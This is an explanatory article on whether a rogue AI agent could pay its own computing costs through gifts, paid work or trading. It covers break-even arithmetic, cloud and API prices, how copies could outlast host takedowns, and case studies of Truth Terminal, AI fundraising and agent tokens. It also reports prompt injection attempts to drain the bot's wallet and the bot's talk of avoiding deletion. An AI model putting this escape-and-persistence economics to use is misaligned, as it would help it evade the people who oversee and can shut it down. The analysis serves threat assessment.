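# Whether a rogue AI could fund itself through honest work, trading or gifts

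## What self-funding means and what it costs

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs without the permission or control of any person or organisation. It would need money to pay for the computers it runs on. People might give it money or pay it for work, or it might make a profit by trading. If that income covered its bills, it could keep running without stealing, though discussions of the danger often assume that it would get its money by fraud.

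The systems at issue are agents, which are AI models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, so that they can carry out many steps towards a goal. An agent is self-funding when the money it receives covers its running costs without a human sponsor making up any shortfall. Those costs are what it pays for computation, tools, storage, transaction fees and failed attempts.

A gift is money that someone knowingly sends for nothing in return. Paid work means doing a job or selling something for a fee. Trading means buying and selling assets in the hope of a profit, at the risk of a loss. Fraud gets money by deceiving the person who pays. Theft of computation, in which an agent runs on machines without their owners' consent, brings in no money but removes a cost, so the agent may need very little income. The same is true of a model that runs unnoticed on its developer's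 machines, since the developer pays for the chips and electricity. The question of self-funding arises for an agent that has to buy or rent its computing power.

### Where the concern came from

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gave the worry an early and fairly precise form. The researchers, from METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, wanted to test for an ability they named "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has this ability if it can make money, use it to buy more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another. They left out the ability to escape from a developer because they wanted a measure that would still apply after someone leaked or stole the model's files.

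Kinniment and colleagues gave freelance work and cybercrime as examples for the money part of their definition, but none of their twelve tasks involved earning money honestly. The tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing an openly available model on a rented server, and getting a consenting student's password with a phishing email. The four simple agents they tested, built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, finished only the easiest tasks, and the researchers judged them far from capable of surviving on their own. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the paper now matters mainly for its definition.

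### Four levels and a break-even condition

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) addresses the economic part of the problem. It describes an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without ongoing human involvement. Such a system need not start out rogue. A developer might launch one for profit or as an experiment, then lose interest or control.

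They describe four levels of independence:

- At level 1 an agent can use tools and work through long tasks, but a sponsor supplies the accounts, the computers and the means of payment. The sponsor can end everything by stopping the program or cancelling its passwords.
- At level 2 the agent holds and spends its own money, for instance through a wallet (software that holds the secret keys controlling an amount of cryptocurrency), and earns enough to cover its costs.
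- At level 3 it can start copies of itself on new machines and hand over its keys, memory and instructions, so that the loss of one machine no longer ends it.
- At level 4 it can also change its own strategies and code, test the changes and undo the bad ones, as platforms alter their rules and old sources of profit dry up.

The step from level 1 to level 2 is the break-even condition, the point at which expected income equals running cost. Qu and colleagues write it as a sum over some chosen period, such as a day or a week:

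*expected income ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries*

"Inference" is the cost of running the model. "Tools" covers outside services that the agent pays to use, "cloud" covers rented servers and storage, "transactions" covers fees on cryptocurrency payments, and "retries" covers money wasted on failed attempts. An agent that runs its own model on rented chips could enter the rent under inference or cloud, but should count it only once.

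Retries can easily become the largest expense, so estimating the cost of a paid job requires the success rate as well as the price per attempt. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and the client accepts one attempt in four. The agent then spends an average of $4 for every fee it collects, $3 of it on retries.

The cost of a single attempt is also hard to predict. Language models read and write text in small chunks called tokens (unrelated to cryptocurrency tokens), and providers charge by the token. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents working on programming problems use more than a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code, mostly for reading rather than writing, and that costs vary most between runs on the most expensive problems. Two runs of the same prompt can differ by a factor of 30, according to earlier research cited in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026).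 That paper also found that one trial run costing eleven cents predicted spending on a new task, across different instructions and settings, typically to within 36%, compared with 161% without a trial. An agent could in principle use such a trial to price a job before taking it, at least in programming, where the measurements were made.

Strictly, breaking even in expectation is not enough for lasting survival. An agent whose income exactly matches its costs on average, but varies from week to week, will eventually exhaust a limited fund, just as a gambler who keeps playing a fair game eventually goes broke. The agent needs an average surplus and enough savings to get through the bad weeks. Qu and colleagues allow for a reserve in their description of how the agent would budget, but the formula has no term for it.

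### Why money does not stop a host from pulling the plug

A level 2 agent runs on somebody's machine, and whoever operates that machine can shut the agent down instantly, however much money it has. Its cryptocurrency would remain, since no company can switch off a wallet, but no program would be left to spend it.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out advanced chips for fixed periods that customers pay for in advance. The machines begin to shut down thirty minutes before the period ends, and AWS terminates anything still running when it expires. An agent on such a machine has to keep finding somewhere else to run, even if nobody objects to it.

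Level 3 of Qu and colleagues' scheme addresses this. They argue that a family of copies persists when new copies come online faster than hosts and authorities take old ones down. They compare only these two rates, but starting a copy also costs money. Besides its running costs, each copy must therefore earn the cost of a replacement multiplied by the rate at which copies are taken down. Suppose a copy runs on a server that costs $1,000 a day, paid two days ahead, and hosts close it once every ten days and keep the whole prepayment. It loses $2,000 every ten days, which adds a fifth to its running costs. An agent that only just covers its running costs cannot pay this, so its family of copies dies out.

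Qu and colleagues argue that the separate parts of all four levels already exist, and they regard such agents as a near-term possibility. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods in realistic conditions, and that no comprehensive benchmark measures income and cost together. The lack of such a benchmark makes the question harder to settle, because a test that measures only whether an agent completed a task doesn't show whether it earned more than it spent.

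### What an hour costs

The costs, at least, can be estimated from published prices. A useful example is $50,000, the size of the grant in the 2024 Truth Terminal episode, in which people sent money to a chatbot persona.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, says its M2.5 model of early 2026 costs $1 an hour to run at 100 tokens a second and 30 cents an hour at half that speed. At $1 an hour, the figure Qu and colleagues quote, $50,000 keeps an agent running continuously for about 5.7 years.

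These figures come from the seller, and they fit a model that mostly writes. Writing 100 tokens a second for an hour produces 360,000 tokens, which cost 86 cents at MiniMax's price of $2.40 per million. That leaves 14 cents of the dollar for reading, enough for less than half a million tokens at 30 cents per million. Agents read far more than that because they repeatedly reread their instructions, files and earlier steps. On a standard test of fixing bugs in real software, MiniMax reports that M2.5 used 3.52 million tokens per task and took 22.8 minutes, or about 9.3 million tokens an hour. At the listed prices, that costs roughly $2.80 to $3.50 an hour, depending on how much of the total is writing. A discount for text the model has already processed would bring the cost back down towards a dollar an hour. Without one, the $50,000 lasts between a year and a half and two years.

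Stronger models cost more. MiniMax says its model costs a tenth as much per task on the same test as Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from Anthropic at the time, and takes almost the same time to run. If that ratio holds, an agent using the Anthropic model would spend about $28 to $35 an hour and use up the fund in 60 to 75 days.

The other way to run a model is to rent the chips. Large models run on GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel, and the biggest models need several because they do not fit in one GPU's memory. Providers commonly rent them in sets of eight. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, due for revision in October 2026, lists eight of Nvidia's H100 chips at $41.53 an hour in most US regions and eight of the newer B200s at $98.84. Other providers charge less. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (November 2026) found a median of $3.92 an hour for a single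 H100 among the providers it tracks, one of which, Lium, charged $1.79. Nebius, an AI cloud company, raised its H100 price to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

| What the agent runs on | Price per hour | How long $50,000 lasts | Cost of a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 through an interface, MiniMax's own figure | $1.00 | 5.7 years | $8,800 |
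| M2.5 through an interface, with an agent's reading included | $2.80–3.50 | 1.6–2 years | $25,000–31,000 |
| Eight H100s at Lium's price (Sarı) | $14.32 | 145 days | $125,000 |
| Eight H100s at the median price (Sarı) | $31.36 | 66 days | $275,000 |
| Eight H100s at Nebius (Asianet Newsable) | $36.00 | 58 days | $315,000 |
| Eight H100s, most US regions (AWS) | $41.53 | 50 days | $364,000 |
| Eight B200s (AWS) | $98.84 | 21 days | $866,000 |

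The durations and yearly totals are simple arithmetic, and they assume constant use, constant prices and no income. They also leave out tools, transaction fees and the cost of failure, so a real agent would run out of money sooner.

### Buying answers or renting chips

The gap between the top and the bottom of the table comes mostly from whether the agent buys tokens or rents chips. A company that offers a model through an API runs it on its own chips, serves many customers from the same machine and charges each of them by the token, so a customer who sends nothing pays almost nothing. Someone who rents chips pays for every hour, including hours when the chips are idle.

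A rented server can also handle many requests at once, which narrows the gap for an agent with many jobs. At the prices above, eight H100s cost about as much as nine to fifteen streams of work on M2.5 through the company's interface. An agent running a dozen jobs in parallel might therefore do as well on a rented server, but an agent with one job would be paying for capacity that it mostly didn't use.

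The two arrangements also differ in who can stop the agent. A company that keeps its model's files private can close the agent's account, and the agent then has to open another or use a different model. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose files are public so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it, can't stop the agent from using the model. MiniMax has put M2.5's files on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. If MiniMax closed the agent's account, the agent could buy the same model from another seller or run it on rented chips. The owner of those chips could then cut it off. Only an agent with its own hardware avoids depending on such an owner, and somebody has to take delivery of that hardware and plug it in.

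The cheaper route is also the one a company can most easily refuse to provide, while the more independent route costs about ten times as much for an agent with a single stream of work. Anyone who claims that a rogue AI could run on a dollar a day, or a dollar an hour, should say which route they mean.

It is also unclear whether self-funding will get easier over time. Qu and colleagues expect falling costs to widen the range of things an agent can do at a profit, and the price of a given quality of answer may well keep falling as models become more efficient. But chip rents have risen. AWS still shows a worked example from March 2025 in which eight H100s cost $31.46 an hour, so its price has since risen by about a third. Over 2026, up to early autumn, rents rose 35% for H100s and 160% for H200s, a later version, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported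 in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage to demand for Anthropic's products, the spread of open models and the money that AI companies have raised to spend on chips.

A related dispute is whether AI agents cost more per hour as the tasks they can manage get longer. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, finds moderate evidence that they do. A 2026 reply from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares the cost of the AI with the cost of a human doing the same task and finds that this ratio has not risen from one leading model to the next. On its figures, progress barely slows even if spending on each task is capped at a thirty-second of the human cost. This ratio is the relevant measure for an agent that sells its labour,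 because human wages roughly set what clients will pay. If Redwood Research is right, computation would cost the agent far less than it could charge for any job it can finish, and the difficulty would be finishing jobs and getting paid.

### Surviving, growing and competing

How much money an agent needs depends on what it is supposed to do. Keeping one copy running is cheap. On the figures above, a year of constant work on an inexpensive model costs between $9,000 and $31,000, less than many full-time salaries. Qu and colleagues reply to sceptics that an agent could support itself in a narrow line of business, or only some of the time, and as far as cost goes, the prices support this. An agent that buys its answers through an interface can stop buying when money is short and leave a small program waiting on an ordinary server. At Nebius's new rates, as reported by Asianet Newsable, two virtual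 processors and four gigabytes of memory cost about five cents an hour, or some $420 a year. At that rate, the $50,000 would cover more than a century of waiting, provided someone kept accepting the agent's payments.

Funding growth would be harder than funding a single copy. Kinniment and colleagues were worried about what a system might accomplish with "thousands or millions of copies" and years to run. A thousand copies working constantly on the inexpensive model would cost $9 million to $31 million a year, and a million copies would cost $9 billion to $31 billion. Ten doublings would turn one copy into about a thousand, but income would have to double each time too, and the copies would be competing for the same clients, donors and trades. They would also open more accounts and rent more machines, which would give hosts more chances to notice them.

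Qu and colleagues answer that even a few such agents could matter, and point to early malware and botnets, which began on the fringe and had lasting effects. The comparison is a poor fit for an agent that earns its money honestly. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and its operator pays no rent on them. An agent living on honest income has to pay for every machine it adds, so its growth, unlike a botnet's, depends on its profits.

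Competing with large organisations takes far more money still. A single cabinet of 72 B200 chips rents for $762 an hour at AWS, so $50,000 would pay for less than three days. According to Asianet Newsable, Elon Musk said in autumn 2026 that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres. That is 800,000 times the $50,000 fund. A small agent does not have to match such spending to keep running, but it rents from the same limited supply of chips, so its rent rises when large buyers push up the price.

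## Truth Terminal: how a chatbot came to be sent money

The $50,000 in these estimates is roughly the amount in bitcoin that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent in July 2024 to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on X (some writers call it Terminal of Truths). In October strangers sent it a new cryptocurrency, whose price rose so fast that the bot's holdings passed a million dollars, and news outlets called it the first AI millionaire. The senders knew that the account belonged to an AI, so the episode is a fair test of whether an AI persona can attract money honestly. But it is weak evidence of whether an AI could do so independently, because Andy Ayrey, the New Zealand artist and web designer who built the bot, was the intermediary in almost all its dealings with the outside world.

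### The model and its training

In March 2024 Ayrey set two copies of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, talking to each other indefinitely, and published the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one conversation the two copies made up a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene picture that circulated as a prank on the early web. Ayrey wrote a paper about the religion in April and named Claude as co-author, according to the timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* (2024).

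Truth Terminal grew out of this project. Ayrey fine-tuned Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, by training it further on a smaller collection of text. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes this text as Ayrey's conversations with Claude. Ayrey said the text was perhaps 500 megabytes in Agnew's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

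He told the online magazine Pirate Wires that he had wanted a copy of himself, but a coding mistake filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused to do something. The resulting model wrote like a crude, attention-seeking teenager on an old internet forum. It also wrote about not wanting to be deleted and about getting onto other computers. These remarks gave the bot a character that people could root for, but they are weak evidence that it planned to escape or support itself, because the conversations used to create it were often about self-awareness.

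The X account opened on 17 June 2024, by Blockworks' dating.

### Andreessen's grant

Andreessen started following the bot when it had only a few dozen followers, according to The Information. On 8 July he posted a call to free it, and a public exchange followed, at first about which of them might buy the other. The bot's posts then rejected a sale and asked for a "mandate" that its intentions be respected. Andreessen suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what it needed.

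According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, Truth Terminal asked for a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security in case something impaired its ability to make money. The two sums total $30,000 to $45,000, so a grant of $50,000 left at least $5,000 for the processor.

The bot also posted about a token it might launch one day, which only people who had interacted with it enough would be able to buy. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that users soon began "farming" conversations with the bot. So some of the attention it received that summer came from people who hoped to make money from it.

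Andreessen accepted the terms and asked for a bitcoin address. The model posted one with the word "reflections" added to the end, and Ayrey removed it, as he admitted in a post quoted in Moneycessity's *This AI just changed investing forever*. An Argentine feature, MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, says instead that the model invented the address and Ayrey created a real wallet just in time to save the money. The payment depended on Ayrey in both versions, but without him the bitcoin would probably have stayed with Andreessen, because bitcoin addresses contain a check against typing errors and payment software would have rejected either string.

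Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) dates the transfer to 9 July and adds that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey. According to MDZ, the grant first paid for access to an image generator, and the $1,000 fee went to Ayrey, the bot's owner.

### A coin that neither of them made

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency token based on a joke or trend. Unlike a share in a company, which may pay dividends, it gives its owner no claim on any earnings, so it is worth only what the next buyer will pay. Anyone can create one in minutes on Pump.fun, a website that issues tokens on the Solana blockchain. Lazar describes swarms of automated accounts on X that look for popular jokes, draw attention to them and promote new coins based on them.

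On 10 October 2024 somebody used Pump.fun to create a coin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, after a phrase in the bot's posts. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* identifies the creator only by a Pump.fun username. Ayrey says that neither he nor the bot made the coin, although Lazar notes that Ayrey had hinted in August at doing something similar.

Traders who had bought GOAT then coaxed the bot into talking about it, Squiffs reports, until it posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." This worked because the model wrote its posts in response to other people's, so when traders filled its feed with talk of coins, coins became the most likely subject of its next post. Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation the model generated for him was an advertisement. Pirate Wires reports that the model once posted about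 a token after someone threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to limit its interactions with crypto accounts.

Accounts differ on how spontaneous the endorsement was. According to The Information, the bot promoted GOAT without any prompting from Ayrey. But Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* reports that Ayrey later told the BBC he had asked the model several times whether it backed the coin, got a yes each time and then approved the post. Both accounts could be true if the traders' replies led the model to talk about GOAT and Ayrey checked its answer before approving an endorsement.

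The bot came to own GOAT because a user on X asked it for a Solana address so that people could send it some. The account replied with one, though humans had to help set up the wallet, according to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) by Arkham, a company that tracks cryptocurrency wallets. Arkham counted 1.93 million GOAT there in mid-October, worth about $635,000, and about $21,000 of other memecoins. Within six days of the launch, the market value of all GOAT rose from $4,000 to more than $300 million.

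These tokens were gifts only in a loose sense. According to Pirate Wires, scammers and fans made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour and sent some to its wallet, hoping the exposure would raise the price. A coin's creator can give away a large number at almost no cost, and gains if a mention by the bot makes the rest more valuable. Much of what arrived was closer to the free samples companies send to celebrities than to charity. Andreessen's bitcoin was different, because he could have spent it on anything and he attached no conditions to it.

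### A millionaire on paper

On 20 October GOAT reached $0.52. The claim that Truth Terminal had become a millionaire comes from one multiplication, which Lazar gives:

*1.93 million tokens × $0.52 ≈ $1.0 million*

This is a paper value, the number of tokens held times the last price, and it was a tiny part of the sums in the headlines. Protos traces a viral story in which the AI had launched a memecoin worth $225 million. That figure is the last price times all of the roughly one billion GOAT in existence, and the bot's wallet held 0.2% of them. Ayrey reported holding another 1.25 million himself, and Blockworks says all the GOAT in both wallets came as gifts.

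A sale can bring much less than the paper value, because each token sold pushes down the price of the next. Many memecoins trade through automated pools, each of which holds a stock of the coin and a stock of dollars (or another currency). In the most common design, the pool sets its price so that the two amounts multiplied together stay constant. Ignoring fees, a seller then receives

*cash = D × n / (G + n)*

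where *D* is the dollars in the pool, *G* the coins in the pool and *n* the number of coins sold. However large *n* is, the seller can never get more than *D*.

Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price* listed GOAT at $0.0102 in 2026, with a market value of $10.2 million and about $523,000 in its pools. If one pool holds all of that $523,000 and half of it is dollars, *D* is about $261,000 and *G* is about 25.6 million coins. Selling 1.93 million coins would then bring $18,300, 7% less than their paper value of $19,700. Selling a tenth of all GOAT, with a paper value of just over $1 million, would bring only $208,000. The real losses would be smaller because GOAT also trades on ordinary exchanges, where buyers could buy more of the coins.

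In autumn 2024 the market was far deeper. On 27 November traders exchanged about $407 million of GOAT at a price of $0.84, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?*. The bot's 1.93 million tokens would have been 0.4% of that day's trade. Lazar thought the bot could probably have sold them and kept a good part of their value.

The greater danger was that other holders might rush to sell if they learned the bot was selling. Anyone can watch a public wallet, and GOAT's appeal rested on the bot's enthusiasm for it. Nobody tested this, and in November Ayrey promised that there would be no buying or selling until he had published rules for the wallet.

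### What became of the holdings

GOAT peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*. The table covers the original 1.93 million tokens from their arrival to 2026.

| Date | Price of GOAT | Paper value of 1.93 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2024 (Arkham) | $0.33 | $635,000 |
| 20 October 2024 (Lazar) | $0.52 | $1.0 million |
| 17 November 2024 (CoinMarketCap) | $1.36 | $2.6 million |
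| April 2026 (CoinMarketCap) | $0.019 | $36,000 |
| October 2026 (CoinGecko) | $0.014 | $27,000 |

At the October 2026 price, the tokens would pay for about a year of constant work on the inexpensive model priced earlier. Andreessen's $50,000 would have paid for more, even if Ayrey had kept it in dollars.

Reports that the bot was worth tens of millions of dollars date from early 2025 and mostly reflect the value of a different coin, Fartcoin. In an Infinite Backrooms conversation, the model had listed ideas for raising money and picked "Fartcoin" as its favourite. Traders found the transcript and launched a coin with that name. GOAT was later no longer the wallet's largest holding, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*. Solana Compass puts the whole wallet's peak value at more than $66 million, a figure the BBC took from Dune, which analyses blockchain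 records.

MDZ treats the $66 million as the AI's earnings and connects it with GOAT's peak. The original GOAT tokens were never worth more than about $2.6 million, but Fartcoin can account for most of the total. According to CryptoRank, a private sale in January 2025 took 15 million Fartcoin out of the wallet and left $7.41 million worth at $1.45 each, or about 5 million coins, so the wallet held about 20 million before the sale. Pirate Wires puts the value of all Fartcoin at $2.4 billion in the same month. If about a billion coins existed, as with GOAT, each was worth about $2.40 and the wallet's 20 million were worth about $48 million.

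The private sale is the clearest case of paper value becoming money. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that the bot's financial committee and Ayrey accepted an offer from an anonymous buyer because they wanted to avoid disturbing the market. The deal closed on 21 January 2025, and the buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect prices. At $1.45 each, the 15 million coins were worth nearly $22 million on paper, although a buyer who accepts such a restriction will normally want a discount.

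Part of the proceeds went into buying more GOAT. Ayrey said the foundation he had set up to hold the bot's assets could now afford to hire a team, make grants and buy equipment such as GPUs. The wallet may therefore hold considerably more in 2026 than the $27,000 in the table. The episode also gave the people who controlled the wallet money they could spend, perhaps a great deal of it.

### Who controlled what

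Ayrey has been fairly open about his part in the bot's posts. In July 2024 he said that the bot wrote them but that he checked them for prejudice and dangerous information before they went out. According to Lazar, Ayrey also chose which posts the bot answered. Ayrey told Agnew that he picked among alternative "branches" of the model's output and steered towards the novel ones. In October 2025 he told the BBC that the bot could not post without him, and that if a draft looked harmful, he asked for more and took the one that best matched what the model seemed to want.

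This selection makes it hard to judge how well the model would have done alone. If one draft in ten were funny and Ayrey picked only those, readers would think the model was funny every time. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call the bot autonomous and say that it generates its posts independently, which is true of the drafting but leaves out Ayrey's approval. Blockworks speculates that he may also have nudged the bot towards Andreessen in the first place. Only Ayrey knows which drafts he rejected, although outsiders can check the payments in blockchain records.

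Humans controlled the money even more tightly. IQ.wiki quotes a post in which Ayrey said that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. MDZ reports that the bot never had access to its Solana wallet. In November 2024 Ayrey moved the funds to a wallet that requires approval from several key holders in different parts of the world. By December, according to a TechCrunch profile cited by Solana Compass, Ayrey and other members of a council had to agree to any transfer.

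Truth Terminal was therefore at level 1 of Qu and colleagues' scheme, with Ayrey as its sponsor. The episode did not test whether a model could hold money, convert a volatile token into something a server company would accept, or pay a bill by itself.

Ayrey's control also protected the money. Lazar reports that many people tried to get the bot to send them its funds through prompt injection, which means writing text designed to make a model follow the writer's instructions. They failed because only Ayrey could move the money. Traders had steered the bot's posts with little more than persistence and a threat about a microwave, so a version that held its own wallet keys might well have given its money away. But relying on Ayrey also carried a risk. On 29 October 2024 hackers took over his personal X account and made about $600,000 by promoting a fake token, Solana Compass reports. They did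 not get into the bot's wallets, but the team moved the funds afterwards.

### What the donors were paying for

Lazar reads the episode as an early sign of an economy in which AI agents do business alongside people. He says the AIs did not act wholly on their own, and he calls Ayrey the bot's proxy, acting on its behalf after consulting it. He focuses on how the bots interacted. GOAT took off partly because Truth Terminal, another AI account called Fi and the coin-promoting bots triggered one another, and he doubts that regulators or markets are ready for such chain reactions.

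Protos draws a much more sceptical conclusion from nearly the same facts. It says that Andreessen invested in a human who could alter the bot's code or switch it off at any time, and that both men played up a story crypto traders wanted to believe. The Daily Dot was also unimpressed, and pointed out that the wallet's money came from memecoin traders' donations. A sceptic could go further and say that the affair was about crypto culture and hardly about AI. Solana has millions of memecoins, and traders have bid up plenty of jokes that weren't written by an AI.

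The deflationary accounts are right about who received and controlled the money, but less convincing about why people sent it. Ayrey's experiments had been a hobby with a tiny audience. Donors were responding to what the model wrote, helped by his selection, and to the fact that an AI had written it. According to Lazar, GOAT's price plummeted when someone took a spelling mistake in a post as proof that a human was behind the account. Buyers were paying partly because Truth Terminal was an AI, so it had no need to pose as a person and would have lost money by doing so.

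Some of them may have been mistaken about what kind of AI it was. In the viral story, the bot created the coin and acted alone. Ayrey denied this, but part of the demand for GOAT probably rested on that error. Others may have been playing along. Fabian Stelzer, a cognitive scientist, compared the interest in Truth Terminal to "an audience wanting to suspend their disbelief" in comments to the BBC reported by Solana Compass. A bot that really did run by itself could tell the same story truthfully, but it would lack the person who corrected Truth Terminal's bitcoin address and kept its money away from strangers who asked for it.

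## Whether gifts and tokens could be a dependable income

Truth Terminal's money came from people with different motives, and a rogue AI could depend on such money only if some of them kept giving. Some gave because the bot amused them or they felt sorry for it. Others, perhaps including Andreessen, wanted to support an experiment. Memecoin creators gave to draw attention to their coins. Speculators who bought GOAT on the open market gave the bot nothing directly, but they set the price of the tokens it had received.

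If the AI truthfully announced that no human was in charge, people who give out of amusement or sympathy would probably keep giving, since GOAT's price fell when traders suspected a human author. Support for research would suffer most, because research donors normally expect someone to answer questions and stop the experiment if it goes wrong, and an AI without an operator can't offer that. A few enthusiasts might still pay just to see what happened. People buying attention might not mind, since they care about the size of the audience and whether the account does what it agreed to do. Speculators might pay more, because part of the demand for GOAT came from the mistaken belief that the bot acted alone, but they would also be the first to leave when the price fell.

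These are guesses. The obvious test would have an AI ask donors to pay for its own upkeep and tell half of them that nobody controls it, but the best-documented experiments raised money for charities.

### AI as a fundraiser for charities

The strongest evidence that an AI can talk people into giving comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 2,888 people, recruited through the website Prolific, to chat by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or, as a control, with an AI about a neutral topic. Afterwards each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

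The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. People who talked to it gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, compared with 6.6 pence more for those who talked to a fundraiser. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors also gave about 13 pence more each. The fundraisers were probably strong competition, because they came from a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour, with prizes for the best.

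This shows real persuasive skill, but the gifts fall far short of an income. The researchers had given people the pound and also paid them about £12 an hour to take part. A typical conversation lasted ten minutes, so the donor's time cost about £2, more than nine times what the AI added to the average gift. An agent that had to pay people at that rate to talk to it would lose money on every conversation, unless they gave much more of their own money than the £1 bonus allowed. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could detect no remaining effect from the AI or the fundraisers.

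The participants also did not know whether they were talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But accepting an argument from an AI is different from giving it money. The facts that worked for Save the Children were about what the charity does for children, whereas a dollar given to an agent buys it 17 minutes to an hour of running time at the prices given earlier.

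Donors do give through a fundraiser they know is an AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) reports that an AI avatar, identified as such, helped raise $2 million for 50 institutions in less than a year, an average of $40,000 each. This account comes from fundraisers who used the tool, and some donors might have given anyway. The money also went to institutions that could vouch for the avatar.

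AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents pursue goals on their own computers, is a closer example of an agent raising money by itself. In spring 2025 its organisers asked four agents to choose a charity and raise as much as they could. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents worked about two hours a day for 30 days, though AI Digest, which hosts the project, elsewhere gives 38 days. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. If the agents had kept the money, it would have paid for running one agent around the clock on the inexpensive model for roughly 23 to 80 days.

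The agents had a lot of help. Visitors talked to them in a public chat room, and one had to point out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had invented an email address for the donors it was trying to thank. The organisers replaced weak models with better ones during the run and urged the agents to stop writing planning documents. Some visitors distracted the agents by getting them to watch cat videos or design games. Reddit suspended one agent for being a bot, and the Claude models refused to tick a box saying they were not robots.

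In April 2026 the organisers set the same goal for much stronger models. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the agents raised only $510 this time, about a quarter of the earlier total. AI Village (2026) had set a target of $5,000 on its donation page for Doctors Without Borders. The agents had made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. When the total stood at $320, one of the agents counted 12 donors, who had given an average of about $27 each (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*).

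Tekofsky mainly attributes the drop in donations to a smaller audience. In 2025 most donations came from people who were watching the agents, and in 2026 fewer people watched, partly because the organisers had closed the chat to humans. An AI fundraiser was also no longer new. The agents made things worse by promoting the campaign mostly to other AIs. On a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The organisers' rule against unsolicited outreach to people, which the Gemini agent mentions, must have reduced donations too, and a rogue AI could ignore such a rule. The comparison shows that a more capable agent can raise less, but with these other differences it doesn't isolate the effect of novelty.

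### Tokens after Truth Terminal

Developers soon tried to do deliberately what Truth Terminal had done by accident. In October 2024 a group launched ai16z, a trading agent named after Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, and funded it by selling a token. The software behind it, now called ElizaOS, is free for anyone to use. Virtuals Protocol, a rival platform, lets developers create an agent and issue a token for it at the same time. More than 17,000 agents had launched there by September 2025, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026). All three authors work at firms with a stake in crypto, which makes their unflattering results more credible.

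They compared the market value of agents' tokens with the agents' treasuries, the assets in each agent's wallet. An agent can pay server bills only from its treasury. The table gives five of their ten examples. The last column shows how long each treasury, at its peak, would have funded one agent at $31,000 a year, the upper estimate for constant work on the inexpensive model.

| Agent | Peak value of all its tokens | Peak treasury | Running time the treasury would buy |
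|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | $2.7 billion | $23.0 million | Over 700 years |
| kotopia | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | 34 years |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $275 million | $172,000 | 5.5 years |
| Vader AI | $143 million | $27,500 | 11 months |
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,200 | 26 days |

An agent with a famous token may still have little to spend. Buyers valued Axelrod's tokens at about 10,000 times the contents of its treasury. The treasuries' values are also only on paper, and they often consist of obscure tokens that would be hard to sell in quantity. Still, several treasuries would have covered a frugal agent's expenses for years if someone had converted them into dollars near the peak.

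Few could have counted on such timing. The agents' tokens fell 93% on average from their highest prices, and most treasuries peaked days or weeks after the tokens did. By the end of November 2025, ai16z's treasury held $138,957, less than 1% of its peak. Withdrawals probably caused some of that decline, since Yu and colleagues still calculate a profit for the treasury. They list only $17,485 for Truth Terminal on the same date, but that figure may leave out assets Ayrey's foundation held elsewhere.

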